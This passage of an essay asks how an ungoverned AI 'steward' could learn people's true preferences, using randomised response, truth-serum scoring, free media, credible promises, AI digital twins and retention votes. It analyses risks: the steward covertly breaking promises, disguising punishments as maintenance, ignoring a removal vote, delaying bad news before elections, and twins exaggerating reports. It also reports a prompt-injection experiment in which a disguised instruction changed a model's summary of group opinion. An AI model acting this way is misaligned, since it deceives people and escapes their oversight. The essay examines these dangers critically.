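Most people would find the second explanation the most sensible, but it probably needs a longer program because it has to specify her biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account of that bias would have to cover how strong it is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

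Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they don't prove it. Even if they are wrong, the steward can't use simplicity to determine whether the farmer wants the pump or wants to avoid it. Any explanation of her behaviour can be altered by reversing everything she wants and making the planner pursue the opposite of what she wants. The altered explanation predicts the same behaviour, and its program is only slightly longer, at least in any reasonable programming language.

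Reading her thoughts would help a great deal. If she thinks "I really must fill in that form" every Sunday and feels annoyed with herself every Monday, hardly anyone would doubt that she wants the pump. But thinking is also something she does, so a stubborn observer could say that she produces these thoughts out of habit too, and no further thought of hers would refute him. We reject his explanation because we assume that regret usually signals a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational.

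Those assumptions let the steward settle the easy cases, but in harder ones people's judgements of their own wants and mistakes aren't stable. In an example that Rasmusen takes from Kuran's book, 46 per cent of white Americans described black people as "irresponsible" when interviewers had first asked about affirmative action, but only 23 per cent did when the questions came in the other order. A steward who read all those minds accurately might still have got two different answers.

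Asking people to reflect doesn't settle it either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people break a standard rule of rational choice. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after the experimenters argued for one answer. The farmer's opinion of her own mistakes may also depend on who spoke to her last.

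### Could the steward simulate a free discussion?

Kuran argued in a 1995 article that revolutions will keep surprising people, partly because thresholds are hidden and a person may not even know her own. She can dislike the government without ever asking herself how many others would have to march before she joined them, so the steward may have no thought to read. Even a small error about one person's threshold could ruin a forecast, as the ten-person society showed.

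Private preferences can also change during the revolt. In a passage that The New Republic quotes, Kuran writes that a bandwagon "may help create the discontent that keeps it in motion", because contented people start to notice the government's failings when others desert it. Leaders encourage this change in preferences. Kuran describes how Khomeini appealed to the poor as someone who would redistribute wealth, and to Marxists as a democrat who would let them prepare their own revolution. Some of his followers presumably did not want an Islamic government until he gave them a reason to.

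Kuran accepts that a theory that predicted revolutions and their timing would prove him wrong. In the same journal issue, the sociologist Randall Collins argued that the right theory and accurate data were enough for prediction, and cited his own prediction of the Soviet collapse. A steward that could read minds would have far better data than Collins had. It might even estimate thresholds that people had never thought about, as a doctor can sometimes predict how a patient will react to a drug she has never taken.

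A steward that nobody could overthrow would have little need to forecast revolutions, but the same ability might let it simulate what people would think of the dam if everyone could discuss it freely. That would resolve several of the earlier difficulties, because the simulated villagers would hear about the cracks in the rock, and the farmer's daughter would hear from women who had become engineers.

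To run the simulation, the steward would need to know how each argument would change each person's mind, including arguments nobody had made yet, most of which it could probably invent itself. It would also have to predict who would speak first, whom people would trust, and what they would come to believe about one another's opinions, since the Russian experiments suggest that those beliefs also matter. And it would have to leave out its own influence, though people who have lived under a steward all their lives may not know how to argue without one.

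Better prediction can't settle what should count as a free discussion. The steward would have to decide how long people talk, whether someone as persuasive as Khomeini may take part, and whether anyone hears the latest poll. If the village rejected the dam after a week of talk and accepted it after a year, the steward could not tell from the simulations which verdict was the village's real one without making another normative assumption.

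The steward could at least find out how much these choices matter. If the simulated village rejected the dam in 990 of 1,000 runs, regardless of who spoke first or how long people talked, the steward would have a good reason not to build it. If the village rejected the dam in only 500 runs, an honest steward would admit that there is no single answer to what people would think.

The villagers couldn't check the result against their own opinions, because they wouldn't have had the discussion. But they could test the steward by holding a real one. The steward would first give a sealed forecast to somebody it didn't control, so that the forecast couldn't influence anyone. The villagers would then talk for a month, vote in secret, and open the envelope. If the forecasts were right in a hundred villages, people would have some reason to trust the steward's simulations of questions they had no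 time to discuss.

Those successes would be weaker evidence about questions people had never been able to discuss openly. If a forecast failed, the steward could always claim that the real discussion had been less free than the simulated one. To rule out that excuse, someone else would have to decide beforehand what would count as a free discussion and a failed forecast.

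## Which institutions could keep a steward informed?

The sealed forecast would persuade people only because the steward could not change it once somebody else held the envelope. Other arrangements that might bring a steward honest answers also require it to give up knowing who said what, choosing what the newspapers print or keeping its office. They differ in how much the steward would lose and in whether anyone could check that it had done what it promised.

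### A booth and a coin

A secret ballot requires the ruler to give up knowing who cast each vote. Voters mark identical papers behind a curtain, and the papers get mixed together in a box. The ruler learns how many people oppose a dam but not whether a particular farmer is one of them. But if all fifty voters in a village reject the dam and officials publish the village's result, everyone knows how each of them voted.

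Randomised response, which grew out of a 1965 proposal by the statistician Stanley Warner, offers similar protection in an interview. In one simple version, 1,000 people each toss a coin that nobody else can see. Those who get heads say "yes" to the question "Do you oppose the dam?", and the rest answer truthfully. Suppose 600 people say "yes". About 500 of them said it because they got heads, which leaves about 100 truthful "yes" answers among the 500 or so people who got tails. So about 20 per cent of people oppose the dam.

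A single "yes" reveals little. All 200 opponents say it, but so do the 400 of the other 800 people whose coins came up heads. Someone who says "yes" therefore has a one-in-three chance of being an opponent, compared with one in five before she answered.

Like list experiments, the method protects respondents but makes the estimate less precise. The steward would have to ask about six times as many people to get an estimate as accurate as honest answers to a direct question. The estimate is also wrong if people don't follow the coin toss. If one opponent in five said "no" whatever the coin showed, only 56 per cent of answers would be "yes", and the steward would conclude that 12 per cent of people opposed the dam, when 20 per cent did.

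The coin protects people much less from a ruler who already knows a lot about them. Suppose the steward infers from the farmer's shopping and friendships that there is an 80 per cent chance she opposes the dam. Among 100 people like her, all 80 opponents would say "yes", and so would 10 of the other 20. Her "yes" therefore raises the chance to 80 out of 90, or 89 per cent. Breaking the rules by saying "no" might not protect her either. If one opponent in five does so, 16 opponents and 10 others will say "no", so a "no" still leaves a 62 per cent chance that she is an opponent.

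Asking repeatedly has a similar effect. Someone who starts at 20 per cent and says "yes" to five questions about the same opinion, with a new toss each time, also reaches 89 per cent.

### Promising not to look

A human ruler can prove that he doesn't know how people voted by letting them inspect the voting booth. That would be harder for a steward, which might recognise a voter from the way she draws a cross on her ballot. People could keep the ballots away from the steward, count them by hand, burn them and report only the totals. But the steward might still predict accurately how someone voted from everything else it knew, and that person couldn't tell whether it had. The better a steward is at predicting votes, the harder it is for voters to believe its promise not to find out how they voted, even if it keeps that promise.

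It would be easier to check that the steward had never collected the data. Separate bodies could hold people's tax, medical and shopping records, and the law could forbid combining them. The steward would then govern less well in some respects. For example, it could no longer check a landlord's bank account to catch a tenant who overstated his rent. It would have to accept some lies of this kind so that other people felt safe giving their honest opinions.

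The steward might prefer to keep its data and make honesty worth people's while.

### Paying for the truth

A ruler who can't tell whether an answer is honest seems unable to pay for honesty. The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed a way round this in 2004, which he called the Bayesian truth serum. Each person answers a question and predicts what share of people will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

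score = log(actual share / average predicted share)

The average is a geometric mean, and the full method also rewards accurate predictions. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) explains why this should favour honesty. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose opponents of the dam believe that 40 per cent of people oppose it, while supporters believe that 20 per cent do, and each side knows roughly what the other believes. An opponent expects the average prediction to be about 26 per cent. She thinks the true figure is 40, so she expects "oppose" to be surprisingly common. For the same reason, a supporter expects "support" to be surprisingly common.

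| | Expected score for "oppose" | Expected score for "support" |
|---|---|---|
| An opponent | +0.42 | −0.17 |
| A supporter | −0.14 | +0.06 |

In the survey method that Weaver and Prelec study, respondents do best by telling the truth if they believe everyone else will. The steward doesn't need to know anyone's true answer. Weaver and Prelec note that an omniscient administrator wouldn't need a survey, but a steward could use the method for questions on which its inferences were poor.

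They tested it by asking 133 people which of 72 names and terms they recognised, 24 of which were invented. Some participants learned that the third of people with the highest truth-serum scores would each earn $25. This group claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than people whose bonus depended on chance, and about as many of the real ones. This held even when the researchers also paid participants 10 cents for every item they said they recognised. In another experiment, people paid according to their scores, without any explanation, claimed fewer invented items as the survey went on. In the first study, the group offered the score-based bonus also took almost a minute longer over the questionnaire, so the payment may have made them more careful as well as more honest.

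Nobody in these experiments had reason to fear the person paying them. If the steward pays $100 for each point of the score, the farmer expects to earn $59 more by admitting that she opposes the dam than by praising it. But a 6 per cent chance of losing $1,000 worth of water for admitting it would cancel that gain. The steward could raise the payment, but a very large reward for opinions might make people suspicious. The steward also has to know her answer to pay her, so the truth serum lacks the anonymity of a ballot unless somebody she trusts scores the answers and passes on the money.

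A second problem arises if she expects other people to lie. Suppose 1,000 people predict that 1 per cent will say "oppose", and only she says it. Her answer is a tenth as common as predicted and costs her $230, whereas "support" would have earned her about $1. Weaver and Prelec acknowledge that honesty is only one of the method's equilibria. In a country where everyone already praises the dam, the payments might reward people for continuing to praise it.

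The evidence on sensitive opinions is discouraging. In *Does Truth Pay?*, Neville and Williams (2025) asked 877 people how far they agreed with ten statements, including that some groups of people are simply inferior to others. Two groups were told that "an algorithm for detecting truth-telling" would score their answers and that the top half would earn a bonus. One of these groups received part of its bonus midway, to show that the researchers would pay. On a scale from 10 to 50, average agreement was 23.1 and 22.9 in these two groups and 25.0 among people who received only a flat fee. The researchers had expected the bonuses to raise agreement, because people usually hide such views.

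Neville and Williams suggest that people may have given more respectable answers because they felt scrutinised. The instructions put participants in a position a little like that of a steward's subjects, who would also have heard that a machine could tell whether they were honest. It is also possible that people thought harder about the statements and sincerely rejected more of them, or that the researchers misjudged which answers were embarrassing. The bonus was also only £1 in total. An earlier experiment of the same kind also failed to find the expected benefit, so a steward would have little reason to rely on this method to learn the opinions people most want to hide.

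### Newspapers a ruler does not control

Sometimes people volunteer information that a ruler would not have thought to ask for. The economists Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin (2009) explain in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* why a dictator might let journalists publish it. He can't watch all his officials, but a free newspaper reports on the ones who steal or neglect their work, so he can dismiss them and reward the good ones. But his subjects can then also read about his own failures and discover how many other people are angry about them.

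A dictator with plenty of oil has less need for competent officials, because the oil brings in money however badly they govern. The theory predicts less media freedom in oil-rich countries, and the economists find this pattern, especially in non-democracies. But oil money can also pay for censors and buy newspapers, so the pattern fits more than one explanation.

In *China's Strategic Censorship*, the political scientist Peter Lorentzen (2014) describes how a government can allow newspapers to investigate local officials but restrict them when social tension is high. Suppose there are 30 scandals in a calm year, and censors let newspapers report all of them. In a tense year there are 90, and the censors again allow 30. Readers see the same number in both years and can't easily tell that things have got worse. The ruler gets much of the benefit of a free press with less danger of revolt.

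But the steward learns about the other 60 scandals only if journalists investigate them, and they may not bother with stories they expect the censors to stop. Under partial censorship, he also learns more about his subordinates than about himself. If a newspaper may criticise a mayor but not the dam's designer, the steward will learn from it about the mayor's mistakes but not the designer's.

A steward that nobody could overthrow could allow a free press at much less risk than a dictator could, because it would not need to fear what readers learned about one another. It might gain more from the arguments the press printed than from having officials exposed, since it could often watch officials itself. If a newspaper printed the objection about cracks in the rock, the villagers' grandchildren could still read it. But the press would have to be able to survive without the steward's money or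 goodwill. China had plenty of newspapers during the Great Leap Forward, and they printed the false reports of record harvests.

### Who can punish a broken promise?

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, argues that a ruler's promises are believable only if he would suffer for breaking them. His model concerns a leader who needs captains to fight for him but can pay them only after he has won, when he would rather keep the money. The same condition would apply to a steward who promised journalists and farmers that they would never lose anything by being honest.

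In one example, a ruler collects 90 a year and has promised 2.5 a year to each of 30 captains, which leaves him 15. A challenger with an equal force arrives every five years on average. The table shows how much the ruler's future income is worth to him now, given the delay and the chance of defeat.

| | Captains can only refuse to fight next time | Captains can depose him at once |
|---|---|---|
| He pays them | 100 | 100 |
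| He cheats them | 360 | 0 |

In the first column, he does best by keeping the whole 90 each year until the next challenger defeats him. Captains who foresee this won't fight for him. In the second column he has to pay, so they can trust him. A leader who wants power therefore gains by gathering his supporters in a court that could remove him. Myerson finds that the weaker court, which can only refuse to fight, no longer restrains the leader when challengers are rare, and a steward without rivals might never face one.

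A benevolent steward could also be tempted to break its word. Suppose the steward has promised not to use the farmer's admissions against her, and she admits that she could manage with less water. The spare water would save a neighbour's crop. If moving the water is worth 50 to the steward and her future honesty is worth 1, the steward does more good by breaking the promise, provided nobody else finds out. If 1,000 farmers would hear of it and stop being honest, the steward would lose 1,000 and should keep its word. Farmers who talk to one another, or read a free newspaper, therefore protect each other much as captains at court do.

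This protection weakens as the steward gets better at inference, because people can't punish it by withholding answers it doesn't need. If it could guess almost everything the farmers might tell it, each farmer's honesty might be worth only 0.01. If all 1,000 then stopped trusting it, it would lose 10, and moving the water would again be worthwhile.

Not everyone would get equal protection, either. Myerson points out that courtiers may not care if the ruler cheats someone they see as an outsider, so that person has no secure claim on the ruler. Farmers might likewise keep trusting a steward that had punished only an unpopular sect for speaking honestly. They might also never notice a punishment that looked like routine maintenance of the water pipes. Auditors could compare how the steward treated critics and supporters, but they would need a list of the critics and would have to keep it secret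 from the steward.

Myerson's ruler is selfish, whereas engineers might build a steward that keeps its promises in all circumstances. Such a steward would need no punishment, but the farmer would still have to decide whether the engineers had succeeded, and she would be risking her own water. Myerson's theory also doesn't easily explain rulers like Stalin, who terrorised his own supporters and kept power. Myerson treats such cases as exceptions, in which early supporters misjudged what their leader would do. People who hand power to a steward could make the same mistake.

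### AI models that speak for citizens

A society could give the farmer her own AI to represent her, rather than asking her to trust the steward. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) studies this idea, which César Hidalgo proposed in 2018. A "digital twin" learns a citizen's preferences and predicts her opinion of policies she has had no time to consider. She could then take part in hundreds of decisions instead of choosing between two parties' programmes every few years.

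The test used 8,719 choices that 267 Brazilians had made between pairs of policies during the 2022 presidential election. Researchers trained language models on data from half the participants, then had them predict the other half's choices from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The models were right about 70 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They usually did better than a rule that assumed people always preferred the proposals of the candidate on their own side. The models were small or old, and a current one with much more information about each person would probably do better.

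All six models predicted liberals better than conservatives, and graduates better than people without a degree. Such differences can distort a total. Suppose half of a region lives in the city and supports the dam, while the other half farms and opposes it. If the twins are right about 80 per cent of city people and 60 per cent of farmers, their answers will put support across the region at 60 per cent, when the true figure is 50.

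A twin also learns from what its owner says and does, so if she has praised the dam all her life, her twin will probably praise it too. It could represent her more accurately if she confided in it, but it would then hold a record of her real views that the steward would want to see. Gudiño-Rosero warns that governments could use such systems to monitor or control people, and argues that citizens should control the models, the code and the data. The thesis also recommends collecting as little data as possible, since limited demographic facts can be enough to estimate what a population wants. If citizens controlled the systems, the steward would have to accept answers from systems it could not inspect.

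Those answers might not be honest, even if each twin understood its owner perfectly. If the steward averaged everyone's figures for the parks budget, Cara's twin, if loyal, would exaggerate on her behalf, and do it better than she could, because it could forecast everyone else's reports. The steward would still need something like a median rule.

People might also attack the system that combines the answers. In another of the thesis's experiments, a language model summarised a group's opinions in a single statement. One participant's contribution contained an instruction to the model disguised as an opinion. With a fairly small model, this changed whether the statement expressed agreement, disagreement or neither in 57.9 per cent of cases. Evenly divided groups were the easiest to manipulate. Defences reduced the figure to 20.2 per cent, but they also altered about 15 per cent of statements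 when nobody had attacked.

Convenience could also do harm. Gudiño-Rosero expects that people who trust their twins may stop trying to understand what they are voting on. The twins would then keep reporting opinions their owners had formed years earlier. As an alternative, the thesis proposes modeling elected representatives from their public speeches and votes. This would protect citizens' privacy, but the steward would learn only what politicians were willing to say in public.

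### A steward that people can remove

The most demanding remedy is to let people remove the steward from power. They could vote every four years, by secret ballot, on whether to keep it. With only two options, nobody gains by voting against her real preference. The steward's promises also need a punishment for breaking them, which the vote would provide. If the steward took water from farmers who had been honest with it, voters could dismiss it, even if it no longer needed their information. Myerson describes campaigns and elections as an "extended court", in which voters judge a leader as his captains once did.

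However, the steward would have to leave when it lost a vote. Myerson argues that a constitution is in danger if its most powerful leader knows that his closest supporters would stay loyal after he openly broke it. A steward's closest supporters might be the engineers who run its computers and the systems that carry out its orders. They would have to stop obeying it after a defeat. If they were copies of the steward, or depended on it for their living, the steward might be able to ignore the vote.

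Voters would also need an alternative to the steward. Myerson suggests that dividing power between regions lets several leaders earn a reputation for governing well and obeying the rules. If people or other AI systems ran some provinces, voters could compare the results, and a defeated steward would have a plausible successor. People might also speak more freely in those provinces, which would let the steward learn what they say when it isn't in charge.

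Elections often fail to make people say what they think, though. When there are more than two candidates, some voters abandon their favourite to stop someone they like less. Groups that could decide the result have a reason to exaggerate their grievances, because a steward that wants their votes will try to satisfy them. The steward would also have new reasons to mislead people. It might delay news of a bad harvest until after the vote, or build an impressive dam instead of repairing the canals. The risk of losing power might also be smaller than it seems, since rulers have used semicompetitive elections to stay in office.

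A retention vote would also give the steward very little information. If 55 per cent of people voted to keep it, the result would not show whether the other 45 per cent objected to the dam, to their taxes or to being governed by a machine. The steward would have to ask them, and they would have the usual reasons not to answer candidly.

Voting also doesn't stop people from influencing one another. A secret ballot lets them vote against their neighbours, but they decide using the arguments they have heard, and their neighbours may have kept some arguments to themselves. Some people will sincerely favour whichever side they believe is winning, as Putin's weaker supporters seem to have done. A secret ballot would count those opinions accurately, but another rumour about the polls could change them before the next vote.
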